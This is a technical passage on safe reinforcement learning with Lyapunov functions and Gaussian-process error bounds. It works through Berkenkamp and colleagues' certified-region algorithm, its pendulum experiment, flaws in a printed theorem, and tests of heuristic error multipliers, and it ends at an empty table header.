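In the scalar example, the uncertainty in b takes the place of βσ. At x = 0.9 the old policy applies u = −0.63, and the predicted next state is 0.8145 with an error of at most 0.0175. With v = x² and L_v = 2, the next value of v lies between 0.628 and 0.698, well below its current value of 0.81. Squaring the extreme next states would give 0.635 to 0.692, so the range from the Lipschitz constant is only slightly wider.

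A new measurement can shift μ, and in the theory β grows with the number of measurements, so a later interval may have a higher upper end than an earlier one. To keep this from undoing a guarantee, Berkenkamp and colleagues intersect each new interval with all earlier ones. This is valid because they assume that the model's error bound holds simultaneously after every measurement, so the true value lies in all the intervals. Suppose a further reading at 0.7, with some sensor error, puts b between 0.472 and 0.588. Used alone, this reading would move the edge for the old policy back from 0.977 to 0.922, but intersecting the new range for b with the earlier one keeps the edge at 0.977.

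### A margin that depends on the policy

As in the 2016 algorithm, a grid stands in for the continuum of states. Every state now lies within τ of a grid point, where distance means the sum of the differences in all coordinates. Let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and L_π that of the policy. A state at distance τ from its grid point receives an action that differs by at most L_π τ, so the state and action together shift by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then shifts by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and v at the next state by L_v times as much. The present value of v can also differ, by up to L_v τ. Adding the two differences in v gives the constant

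L_Δ = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

With U(x, u) for the upper end of the intersected interval, the check at a grid point x is

U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δ τ.

The formula can require a larger margin for a steeper policy even when that policy makes the closed-loop system smoother, because it takes the worst case of each factor separately. In the scalar system with b = 0.5, on the interval from −1 to 1, it gives L_Δ = 11.2 for the gain 0.7 and 13.9 for the gain 1.2. The actual Lipschitz constant of the change in v is 2 for the gain 0.7 and 1.15 for the gain 1.2, because the higher gain cancels the linear term.

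### Choosing a policy and a region together

Berkenkamp and colleagues collect the set of all pairs of a grid state and an action that pass this check. If a policy picks an action from this set at every grid state in V(c), then V(c) is a certified region for that policy. Their idealised algorithm searches over all policies with Lipschitz constant at most L_π for the one that allows the largest c.

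At x = 0.9, ignoring the margin, any action between −2.327 and −0.562 is guaranteed to make v fall. The old policy's −0.63 and the new policy's −1.08 are both in this range. The size of the region depends on how large |x| can get before a policy's action leaves the range for that state. Among the linear policies, the gain 2.1 would extend the edge to 1.904. The policy u = −1.2x − 0.5x³ would reach 6.45, but it is so steep there that its margin would require an extremely fine grid.

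Maximising c to find the largest region does not account for how fast the state approaches the origin. Near the origin, the gain 2.1 multiplies x by −0.9 at each step, so the state overshoots every time and takes 22 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size. The gain 1.2 has a smaller region but achieves the same reduction in a step or two.

### Which actions the machine may try

To learn, the machine must also take actions other than the policy's own. Such an action may raise v, as long as the policy can recover afterwards. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore define a separate set of pairs that are safe to try. It contains every state x in V(c) with every action u for which

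U(x, u) ≤ c.

After such an action the next state is still in V(c), where the current policy is sure to bring it back to the equilibrium.

| Requirement at x = 0.9 | Lowest action | Highest action |
|---|---|---|
| v is sure to fall | −2.327 | −0.562 |
| next state is sure to be in the region for gain 0.7 | −2.404 | −0.485 |
| next state is sure to be in the region for gain 1.2 | −2.808 | −0.081 |

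The action −0.5 takes the state from 0.9 to between 0.927 and 0.962. This raises v, so no policy that relies on v could use the action, but it is a safe experiment even with the old region. The action −0.1 takes the state to at least 1.327. From there the state would diverge under the old policy but recovers under the new one, so the machine may try −0.1 only after the engineer has certified the new policy and switched to it.

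The algorithm selects the safe pair with the widest interval for the next value of v. In the theory, the interval uses one constant L_v for all states, so the ranking still follows σ, as in the 2016 rule. If a local slope of v replaces the constant, the algorithm favours the outer states.

Any exploration method may then steer the machine to the selected state, provided it checks U before every action. If U exceeds c for the proposed action, the machine follows the current policy as a backup. At 0.9, with the old region, a proposed action of −0.4 could lead to 1.062, whereas the backup action of −0.63 leads to at most 0.832. As in 2016, the selection rule assumes that the machine can reach every state in V(c). Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove a theorem on how far the certified region eventually grows.

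### From the theory to a working algorithm

Nobody can search all Lipschitz policies exactly. In the practical algorithm, the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and gradient descent lowers the sum, over many states, of

r(x, π(x)) + γ J(μ(x, π(x))) + λ [U(x, π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δ τ].

Here r is the cost of one step and J is the policy's value function on the mean model. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies each later cost once more for every step of delay. The bracket is positive where the policy fails the check, and the weight λ, set to 1, makes such failures expensive. Each round of the algorithm has the following steps:

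1. Improve the policy by gradient descent on this sum.
2. With the policy now fixed, find the largest c for which every grid state in V(c) passes the check.
3. Select the safe pair with the widest interval, drive the machine there and measure the next state.
4. Update the Gaussian process.

The bracket enters the sum as a penalty, so a large decrease in v at one state can offset a failure at another. Gradient descent may therefore return a policy that fails at some states. This does not endanger the machine, because the second step certifies only what the finished policy achieves, and V(c) ends below the lowest failing state. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the trade-off as keeping the safety guarantee but giving up the exploration guarantee. The individual shortcuts differ in this respect.

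| Shortcut | Safety | Growth of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with a penalty | kept, because the check follows | largest region no longer guaranteed |
| Trying only actions close to the policy's own | kept | faster in practice, but may miss informative actions |
| Local slopes of v in place of one constant | kept if each slope bounds v throughout the states concerned | faster |
| β = 2 throughout | no longer covers all states jointly | faster |

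With β = 2, the interval holds with high probability only at each state separately, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, so the theorem's safety guarantee does not apply to the experiment.

### Fifty measurements on a simulated pendulum

The experiment uses the same kind of simulated pendulum as the 2016 study, again with a linear prior model that underestimates the mass and ignores friction. A policy that is optimal for this model pushes too weakly, and its region of attraction on the true pendulum is small. The learned policy is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that after 50 data points the certified region had grown well beyond the initial set and lay inside the true region of attraction, that control had improved drastically, and that the pendulum never fell.

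The numbers here come from their published code, *safe learning*. The masses and the 30-degree limit are the same as in the 2016 study, but the true friction coefficient is now 0.1. The safety check runs on a grid of 2,001 by 1,501 states, about 3 million, and the discount factor is 0.98. There are five rounds of learning, each with ten measurements followed by 200 steps of gradient descent. Exploratory actions stay very close to the policy's own, differing by at most 2% of the motor's limit.

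The simulation code takes each measurement by evaluating the true dynamics directly at the selected state and action. The pendulum does not have to travel there, so the experiment does not test the backup policy at the edge of the region. A conference reviewer of Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper raised the same point about its one-dimensional illustration, writing that in reinforcement learning one cannot simply sample a state and an action but may have to plan over many steps to reach them. In this experiment, "never fell" means that the selected state-action pairs led to recoverable states.

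The learner in *safe learning* also has some knowledge of the true pendulum. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics comes from a linearisation of the true system, and the difference between the true and the wrong linear model sets the scale of the kernel. On real hardware, the engineer would have to guess both. The code compares the old and new control in a single run from a lean of 30 degrees. The result shows that the parts of the algorithm work together on a well-understood system, but not how often the method would fail across many systems or with poorer prior knowledge.

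### The centre of the region

As in the 2016 algorithm, no grid can certify the states next to the origin. Certification requires v to fall by more than L_Δ τ, which is impossible where v is no larger than L_Δ τ to begin with. In the scalar system with b = 0.5, gain 0.7 and τ = 0.001, this margin is 0.0112, so every state with |x| below 0.106 fails, even if the engineer knows the dynamics perfectly. Using the local slope of v, which is small near the origin, shrinks the uncertified region to |x| below about 0.012.

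The initial policy π₀ has to cover the centre. In their theory, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that taking the action π₀(x) at any state x in the initial set produces the required decrease in v. A new policy then passes at the grid states in this set where it takes the same action as π₀. But where v is below the margin, this assumption amounts to claiming that the next value of v is negative. The grid argument therefore fails at those states, and the proof must treat the centre separately.

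In the code, the initial set is a fixed list of states, which the documentation for safe_learning's *Lyapunov* describes as "known to be safe a priori". But as the network learns, its actions change everywhere, including at the centre, and the check does not require the new actions there to stabilise the pendulum.

Suppose that, in the scalar system, the engineer takes all states with |x| ≤ 0.5 as safe because the policy u = −0.7x stabilises them, and the algorithm then arrives at the gain 2.3. Each step now multiplies x by −1.1 + bx². From 0.5 to about 2.0, v falls for every b still possible, so the check would pass on a fine enough grid. Near the origin, however, the state's magnitude grows by about 10% per step and its sign changes each time. With b = 0.5, the state ends up alternating between 0.447 and −0.447. The certified set is still forward invariant, so the state remains in it, but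 the set is no longer part of a region of attraction.

One remedy is to keep π₀ near the centre, inside a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function for π₀, and use the new policy outside that set. The new policy brings the state into the inner set in finitely many steps, and π₀ then keeps it there and brings it to rest. The check must also cover grid states just inside the inner set, since a state outside the set may have one of these as its nearest grid state.

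Alternatively, one can accept a weaker guarantee. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, study policies that steer a probability distribution towards a target and face the same difficulty with a constant error bound. They prove a decrease only outside a residual set around the target, whose size follows from the error. For a machine, this would guarantee that it comes close to the equilibrium, but not that it settles exactly there.

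### The edge of the region

The larger margin of the 2016 algorithm helped at the outer boundary of V(c), where a state's nearest grid state may lie just outside V(c) and go unchecked. In the 2017 version, the nearest grid state can be τ away, which is the largest distance the margin covers. The nearest checked grid state can be almost 2τ away, even in one dimension. The proof nevertheless assumes that the algorithm checked the nearest grid state for every state in V(c).

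Shrinking the set slightly closes this gap. At a grid state within τ of x, v is at most L_v τ higher than at x. So if all grid states in V(c) pass, the conclusion holds for every state in V(c − L_v τ) except the centre. In the scalar example with τ = 0.001, this moves the edge inwards by about 0.001.

### When a discounted value function falls

The argument that a value function falls at every costly step holds only without discounting. Berkenkamp and colleagues rely on it when they use J as v, although their experiment discounts later costs. With discounting,

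J(x) = r(x, π(x)) + γ J(x⁺),

and solving for the next value gives

J(x⁺) − J(x) = [(1 − γ) J(x) − r(x, π(x))] / γ.

The value J falls only where the immediate cost exceeds (1 − γ)J. With γ = 0.98, if a state has an immediate cost of 1 and a value of 60, J rises to (60 − 1)/0.98 ≈ 60.2 at the next state.

The quantity (1 − γ)J is a weighted average of the present and all future costs, with less weight on later ones. J therefore falls at the next step when the present cost is above this average and rises when it is below. If the cost depended only on the angle, a pendulum swinging through the upright position would have no present cost, so J would rise at the next step even if the policy were bringing the pendulum to rest.

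*Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) shows how restrictive this is for linear systems with quadratic costs. In an example with two state variables, the optimal policy stabilises the system for every γ above 0.12, but the immediate cost exceeds (1 − γ) times the value at all states only for γ of 0.97 or more. For γ between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal policy leaves the system unstable. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) attributes such failures to short-sightedness, since a policy that discounts future costs too quickly offers no guarantee for long-term behaviour. Shen and colleagues set γ = 1 in their proof that the optimal value serves as a Lyapunov function.

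Discounting does limited harm in the pendulum algorithm, because J is only a candidate Lyapunov function and the grid check tests whether it decreases. If J rises at some state, c must stay below J's value there, so discounting can shrink the region V(c) but cannot make an unsafe state pass the check. The same is true of errors in J that come from the mean model, which is wrong at first. A comment in *safe learning* argues that J should approach a true Lyapunov function as the model improves, but this again assumes an undiscounted value.

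De Brusse and colleagues prove that the value function can also be repaired: adding a suitable quadratic term yields a Lyapunov function exactly when the closed-loop system is stable. They also found a weaker condition that guarantees stability in their example for γ ≥ 0.30, but it does not produce a Lyapunov function, and drawing the region for a nonlinear system requires one.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, also add a correction term, and require only that a weighted average of v over the next few steps be lower than its current value. They illustrate this with the system x⁺ = 2x + u, which the optimal policy stabilises for γ above 1/3. An established test with a correction term certifies stability only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this threshold to 0.623, and longer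 averages bring it close to 1/3. In one dimension J is a multiple of x², so it decreases on its own whenever the system is stable, and the 0.809 threshold is due more to the test than to J.

For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues use a neural network for the correction term and certify policies on standard simulated benchmarks. Their relaxed condition would need care in safe exploration because it lets v rise for a few steps. The state can leave V(c) during those steps, so V(c) is no longer forward invariant. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds the cost around a control Lyapunov function, a function that some available action can always lower, and derives a decrease condition for the discounted value near the equilibrium.

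Discounting also has advantages. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) bounds how much the value can differ between two states, and the bound tightens as γ falls. A smoother v has a smaller L_v and needs a smaller margin. In a cart-pole example in *safe learning*, the choice of γ is a compromise, because a low γ favours a well-behaved value function and a high γ favours a policy with a larger region of attraction.

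Using cost as the measure of safety also limits the tasks one can express. A reviewer of Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper pointed out that the method has difficulty with tasks whose most rewarding states lie close to dangerous ones.

### States that a new region leaves out

If v is the value function of the current policy, its sublevel sets change shape whenever the policy changes. Suppose the old region is the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² ≤ 1 and the new one is 4x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The state (0.9, 0) is in the old region but not in the new one, so if the system is in that state when the policy changes, no certificate covers it. This cannot happen in the idealised algorithm with a fixed v, because the algorithm's set of safe pairs never shrinks.

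Berkenkamp and colleagues reply that one can always go back to the previous policy, whose certificate remains valid. They are considering an update that shrinks the whole region, but the same reply works when the new region omits a single state, provided the switch is delayed. The machine follows the old policy towards the equilibrium and switches to the new one once it is inside the new region. This requires storing the old policy with its region, and both regions must contain a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, so the gap at the centre matters here too.

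The code leaves out this precaution and computes the new region after each round without comparing it with the old one. This does no harm in a simulation where the pendulum never has to travel. According to its documentation, safe_learning by default rechecks all earlier safe states outside the initial set, so the region can shrink. If the user switches this off, earlier safe states still count as safe. That is sound for a fixed policy and a fixed v, but after the policy changes, it is sound only if the old policy remains available for those states.

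Refitting v also rules out simply intersecting the old and new intervals for its value at the next state, because an interval computed for the old function does not bound the new one. One would instead have to intersect the intervals for the next state and derive the interval for v from the result.

Other methods are designed to enlarge the safe region. *Underapproximating Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems Using Implicit Representations* (2024) starts from a small safe region and repeatedly adds states from which the system safely enters the region found so far. Each region therefore contains the previous one, but the method assumes a known system with a fixed policy. In *Neural Lyapunov Redesign*, Mehrjou, Ghavamzadeh and Schölkopf alternate between improving the Lyapunov function and the controller to obtain large safe regions. A poorly shaped v can also leave out much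 of the true region of attraction, so Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) train a network as the Lyapunov function in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*.

### How the grid grows with the number of state variables

A computer can easily check the 3 million grid states of the pendulum experiment, but each additional state variable multiplies their number. The table is based on 1,501 grid values for each added variable and a computer that checks a million states per second.

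| State variables | Grid states | Time for one check of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 million | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 4.5 billion | 75 minutes |
| 4 | 6.8 trillion | 78 days |
| 6 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 480,000 years |

A pole on a cart has four state variables, and an arm with three joints has six. The number of grid points grows faster than the table shows because distances add up over the coordinates. Keeping τ the same with four variables requires half the spacing in each coordinate that two variables need, which multiplies the number of points by another 16. The algorithm also repeats the check in every round.

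Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that the policy need not change in real time, because the machine can run safely on its current policy until the next check finishes. That keeps the machine safe, but if a check takes months or longer, learning effectively stops. One reviewer of the paper accused them of glossing over the problem, since the running time could be exponential in the number of dimensions, and wanted them to state plainly what prevents larger applications. Another reviewer found the pendulum too simple to be a convincing test.

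For larger systems, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest an adaptive grid like that of Bobiti and Lazar, which their code includes as an option. The exponential growth remains, however, and other ways of computing safe sets on a grid have the same limit. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* cites a computation that took three days for a system with four state variables, and calls exact computation intractable beyond five.

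## How far the certified region is guaranteed to grow

The grid check guarantees that the certified region is safe, but not that it will grow, since an algorithm that never left its initial set would also be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) therefore also prove a result they call full exploration. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm has certified at least as much as an idealised explorer could with the same starting point and restrictions. This explorer may stop well short of the whole region of attraction, so the strength of the result depends on how much the explorer can certify.

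The result applies to a cautious variant of the algorithm. The practical version tests each grid state using the Gaussian process interval at that state. In the variant, a state-action pair can pass only if it is close enough to a pair that the machine is already allowed to try, and the Lipschitz constants determine how close it must be.

### The idealised explorer

The explorer knows the Lipschitz constants. At any pair it may safely try, it can also learn the value of v at the next state with an error of at most ε. It keeps a set S of such pairs, which at first contains the states of the initial set, each with the action of the initial policy π₀. It then repeats three operations, in which the distance d between two pairs is the sum of the differences in all states and actions:

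1. Certify pairs near known ones. If (x, u) is in S, a grid pair at distance d from it passes when v(f(x, u)) + ε + L_Δ d < v(x) − L_Δ τ. The initial pairs count as passed.
2. Find the largest sublevel set V(c) on which some policy with Lipschitz constant at most L_π uses only actions that passed.
3. Add to S the grid pairs that start in V(c) and surely lead back into it. A pair at distance d from a known pair (x, u) qualifies when v(f(x, u)) + ε + L_v L_f d ≤ c.

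The grid is finite, so eventually there is nothing left to add. Call the final set R(ε).

In the scalar system with b = 0.5, let the initial set be |x| ≤ 0.5 with the policy u = −0.7x, and let ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.001. At x = 0.5, the action −0.35 leads to 0.3125, so v falls from 0.25 to 0.098. With L_Δ = 11.2, this decrease certifies the grid pairs up to 0.012 away, including some with states just beyond 0.5, so the region can grow a little. Pairs near its new edge can then certify others. The same measurement lets the machine try pairs up to 0.026 away, because the test for trying a pair uses a smaller constant, L_v L_f = 5.4, and has no grid margin.

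The explorer can also get stuck at the start, because the grid margin makes certification impossible close to the origin (below |x| = 0.106 in this example). If the engineer trusts the initial policy only up to |x| = 0.1, the explorer may add new actions but never a new state, even with ε = 0, so an algorithm whose region never grows could satisfy the theorem.

### How complicated the unknown error may be

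The real algorithm has to learn v at the next state from noisy measurements, which it can do only if the unknown error g is not too complicated. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume, as they did in 2016, that the norm of g is at most a known number B. With the bell-shaped kernel used earlier, any function that rises from 0 to 1 has a norm of at least 1.26 if it rises over a distance of 1, and at least 10 if it rises over a distance of 0.1.

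Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, point out that every function on a finite set of inputs has a finite norm if the kernel is flexible enough. On an interval, the finite-norm assumption can fail. For example, the cubic term 0.5x³ has no finite norm under the bell-shaped kernel, so an engineer who expects such a term needs a kernel that allows polynomials. Even when the norm is finite, finding a bound B on it for a real machine is a separate problem.

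The information capacity γₙ is the largest amount of information about g that n measurements can provide. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and measurement noise σ = 0.1, one measurement provides ½ ln(1 + 1/σ²) = 2.31 nats. Repeating it at the same input adds only 0.34, while a measurement far away adds another 2.31. A kernel for smooth functions makes distant values depend on one another, so γₙ grows slowly. For a machine with q state variables, each visit to a state-action pair counts as q measurements.

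The error multiplier combines the two quantities:

βₙ = B + 4σ √(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

The first term covers the error that would remain without noise, because a function of norm B then differs from the prediction by at most B standard deviations. The second term covers the noise and grows as data accumulate, since the interval must hold at all inputs and after every measurement with probability 1 − δ. The noise need not be Gaussian; it is enough, for example, that it stays between −σ and σ. The formula comes from *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017), which has √2 where Berkenkamp and colleagues have 4.

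The table compares the formulas for B = 1, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, n = 50 and an assumed capacity of 10.

| Source | Standard deviations on each side |
|---|---|
| 2016 theory, √(2B + 300 γ ln³(n/δ)) | 994 |
| 2017 theory | 2.5 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1.5 |
| Both pendulum experiments | 2 |

With the 2016 formula, an interval would be almost 2,000 standard deviations wide, so practically nothing would pass the check. The 2017 formula gives a multiplier close to the one used in the experiments, but only because B and γ are small here. With B = 5, the multiplier would be 6.5.

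### The theorem and its proof

Let N be the number of pairs in R(0), the set that an explorer with perfect measurements would reach. Let n* be the smallest number of measurements for which

n* / (β² γ) ≥ C q L_v² (N + 1) / ε²,  with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²),

where β and γ take their values at n*. If the algorithm always measures at the safe pair with the widest interval, the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

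- The certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- Every pair in the algorithm's safe set leads to a state in that region of attraction.
- The algorithm's safe set never extends beyond R(0), and from n* measurements on it contains all of R(ε).

The two safety statements follow from the checks described in the previous section. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove the growth statement by adapting Sui and colleagues' proof for SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes parameters without testing any setting whose performance might fall below a safety threshold.

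Suppose the safe set stands still for m measurements. Each measurement at a pair with a wide interval provides much information, and the total cannot exceed γ. This limits the sum of the squared widths to C q L_v² β² γ. Because the algorithm intersects its intervals, the widest one can only become narrower while the set stands still. After m measurements, it is therefore no wider than

L_v √(C q β² γ / m).

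Once this is at most ε, the algorithm's estimate of v at the next state is at least as accurate as the idealised explorer's. The algorithm can then add every pair that the explorer could add next. If such a pair exists, the safe set grows. Otherwise, the set already contains R(ε). The set can grow at most N times because it never leaves R(0). Multiplying the length of one standstill by the number of possible standstills gives the bound on n*.

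### Two errors in the printed statement

The 2017 theorem by Berkenkamp and colleagues states that the safe set contains R(ε) for all n > 0. This cannot be right in general, because after one measurement the algorithm has usually not learned enough to leave the initial set. The proof establishes the inclusion only after enough measurements, and the explanation below the theorem also refers to n*. A reviewer of the paper asked how the theorem uses n*, which the statement defines but never mentions again. The group's 2016 theorem correctly states the inclusion at n*.

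The printed condition also has L_v² in the denominator with ε², whereas the 2016 theorem has it in the numerator. The 2017 proof supports the 2016 version because its width is proportional to L_v, so a steeper v requires more measurements.

Rescaling v confirms that L_v² belongs in the numerator. Multiplying v by 10 leaves every sublevel set unchanged and multiplies both L_v and the corresponding ε by 10. The required number of measurements should therefore stay the same, which it does with L_v² in the numerator, whereas with L_v² in the denominator it would fall by a factor of 10,000.

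Berkenkamp's dissertation, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), repeats both errors, although its proof again has L_v² in the numerator. In both proofs, the last corollary also omits the square on β that appears in the preceding corollary. These errors don't affect the two safety statements.

### What the numbers amount to

With noise σ = 0.1, two state variables, 10,000 reachable pairs, ε = 0.1 and L_v = 1, C is 1.73 and the bound requires about 3.5 million × β²γ measurements. If B = 1, δ = 0.05 and the prior standard deviation is 1, β²γ is more than 60, because γ would eventually exceed 10 even if every measurement were of the same pair. The guarantee therefore starts after more than 200 million measurements, whereas the pendulum experiment used 50. At one measurement per second, 200 million would take over six years, not counting the time to move the system between measurements.

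Even 10,000 pairs is small, since the pendulum grid had 3 million states before counting actions. Halving the grid spacing in angle, velocity and torque gives eight times as many pairs and makes the bound about eight times larger, although the machine is no harder to learn. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the safe set grows by one pair at a time and the uncertainty has to shrink again after each addition. In practice, one measurement reduces the Gaussian process's uncertainty about many pairs at once.

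Whether n* exists depends on how fast γₙ grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that γₙ grows more slowly than n for common kernels, but this is not enough. Because β² contains a multiple of γₙ, β²γₙ grows roughly as γₙ², so the condition can be met for every ε only if γₙ grows more slowly than the square root of n. For a Matérn kernel, a common choice for functions with limited smoothness, Chowdhury and Gopalan quote a growth rate that comes to about n to the power 0.71 with three inputs and smoothness 5/2. That is too fast to show that n* exists. However, the grid is finite, and for finitely many inputs Sui and colleagues give a bound that grows only with the logarithm of n. This bound makes n* finite but astronomically large.

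One reviewer of Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper doubted that such guarantees are very useful and asked whether a regret bound would be possible. Regret is the total performance lost during learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. The doubt is justified if the theorem is to be used for planning an experiment. The theorem also doesn't take performance into account, since the algorithm must learn about every safe pair, including those that no good policy would use. Berkenkamp's dissertation proves a regret bound for an exploration method without safety constraints, then discusses how to combine the method with such constraints.

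More usefully, the theorem implies that any exploration method can replace the rule of measuring at the widest interval, provided that it also drives down the largest uncertainty in the safe set. SafeOpt does not need ε to run, but Sui and colleagues point out that the user can stop when the widest relevant interval is no wider than ε. In the Lyapunov variant, exploration is likewise complete in the theorem's sense once the widest interval is at most ε and the safe set has stopped growing, however few measurements that took.

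### Safe states outside the guarantee

The explorer cannot change v, so every region it certifies is a sublevel set of v. A better Lyapunov function might fit the region of attraction more closely, but the theorem gives no way of finding one.

The policy class also limits how far the region can grow. In the scalar system, policies that are zero at the origin and have Lipschitz constant 0.7 cannot bring the state back from |x| = 1, so full exploration within this class ends before that point. A larger constant would allow a larger region, but it would also raise L_Δ and so require a finer grid.

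Some safe states are also never certified because no chain of certified steps leads to them. Suppose v falls everywhere out to |x| = 1, but in a narrow band around 0.8 it falls by less than ε + L_Δ τ. The states beyond the band are safe, yet the certified region ends at the band because any sublevel set that extended past it would include it. Sui and colleagues argue that no algorithm with accuracy ε can establish safety beyond such a limit. Their argument applies to algorithms that generalise only through the Lipschitz constant. A Gaussian process can sometimes certify more because its kernel adds assumptions about the function.

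*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) mentions extensions of SafeOpt that handle several separate safe regions. These methods choose parameter settings, so they can jump between regions, but a machine moving from one state to another has to pass through the states in between.

### Exploration at lower computing cost

The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. The method explores a finite map, such as terrain for a planetary rover, where the result of each move is known but the reward and safety value of each place are not. It assumes a safe starting set, bounded or similarly well-behaved noise,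 and a known Lipschitz constant L for the reward and safety functions, but it does not need a bound on the norm.

For each place, their algorithm stores a few running sums. A new measurement changes only the sums within a fixed distance λ, called the bandwidth, so an update takes the same time however many measurements came before. However, measurements up to λ away can differ from the true value by Lλ, and averaging more of them does not remove this error. With the settings from their test on a map of 20 by 20 cells, Lλ is 0.08, and their formula gives an error bound of 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after 10 and 0.10 after 100.

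The rover enters a cell only if the pessimistic estimate certifies it and a certified path leads back. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never enters an unsafe cell. They also bound the exploration time, including travel. For a chosen error bound b, which must exceed Lλ, exploration ends after at most D · M · N_b moves. Here M is the number of cells, N_b is the number of nearby measurements needed to reach b, and D is the length of the longest shortest path between certified cells. For b = 0.1 and D = 38, the value for an open map of this size, the limit is about 1.5 million moves. Their timing comparison covered 50 to 300 iterations, so this limit is also far above what was run in practice.

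After exploring, the rover follows a policy whose discounted reward is within 2b/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and b above 0.08, the permitted loss is more than 16, compared with a highest possible total of 100 if no single reward exceeds 1.

Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. On the artificial map, neither method entered an unsafe cell, and both found similar rewards. The other test used a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe.

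| Mars test | Murali and colleagues | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration time | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Time for the reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Certified states, as reported | 1,979 | 674 |

The saving in computing time is clear, but the last row cannot be a count of distinct cells, because the map has only 1,600 cells and about a sixth of them are unsafe. The comparison used a version of SNO-MDP that stops expanding its safe set early when the best policy no longer leads toward the boundary, so a smaller set is partly intended.

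The new algorithm suits a rover with a slow processor better than a machine on which trials must be kept few, because it needs more measurements than its rival. It also assumes that the result of every move is known, so it does not replace the Gaussian process in the pendulum problem, where the dynamics are unknown.

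## Tests of learning with guessed error bounds

Both pendulum experiments set the error multiplier β to 2 instead of using the value from the theory. This substitution is common. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues examined SafeOpt, the parameter-tuning algorithm behind the exploration proof, and its variants. They knew of no earlier implementation that used a proved multiplier, and published versions set β to 2, 3 or 4.

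Practitioners use a guessed constant for β because the proved formulas contain the information capacity, which is hard to compute, and the norm of the unknown function, which is hard to know. The resulting intervals are often so wide that the algorithm cannot explore, whereas a constant has worked on real robots. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) calls bounds with a careful but typically heuristic choice of β very useful in practice. However, if a machine must never fail, engineers cannot use trial runs on it to find a good constant.

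### Coverage at one point and coverage everywhere

The choice of two standard deviations comes from the 95% rule for a single Gaussian value, but a certificate needs the interval to hold at all relevant states and actions together, and after every new measurement. For 20 independent predictions, the chance that all of them lie within two standard deviations is 0.954²⁰, or about 39%. For 100 it is below 1%. Predictions at neighbouring inputs are not independent, so a smooth function evaluated on a grid is equivalent to fewer independent predictions than there are grid points, but still to many more than one.

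The 95% figure also assumes that the function is drawn at random from the Gaussian process. A real machine has one fixed function, and only the measurement noise changes when an engineer repeats the experiment. If that function is unusual for the chosen kernel, the interval can miss the true value on almost every data set.

### How often the intervals failed

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm 10 under a bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 0.14. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 readings, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel, set β = 2, and counted a data set as a failure if the function left the error bounds anywhere on a fine grid.

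On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets failed per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882. This is close to the maximum of about 4,450 for a count between 0 and 10,000 with that average. The intervals must therefore have failed rarely for many functions and most of the time for others.

The test was demanding. As Fiedler and colleagues describe it, the readings came only from inputs between 0 and 1, so three quarters of the checked range had no data. Where there are no data, the error interval extends only from −2 to 2, but a function of norm 10 can reach a value of 10. An algorithm that stays close to its data would fail this way less often.

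Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, with each random function as the performance to be tuned. SafeOpt accepts a new setting if the lower end of the interval at a known safe setting, minus the Lipschitz constant times the distance between the two settings, is at or above the safety threshold. They set the threshold slightly below each function's average, so unsafe settings were common.

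On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 tried an unsafe setting. No run did with a valid multiplier, computed from the true norm of 10 for a failure probability of at most 1%. When the multiplier was computed from an assumed norm of 2.5 instead, 1,338 runs tried an unsafe setting, although the guarantee would have allowed only about 100.

This function was the worst of the hundred. The table gives the results for all of them. Its last row shows LoSBO, an alternative algorithm that uses only Lipschitz and noise bounds for safety. Final performance measures the algorithm's estimated best setting on a scale from 0% at the threshold to 100% at the true optimum.

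| Basis of the safety check | Runs not started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
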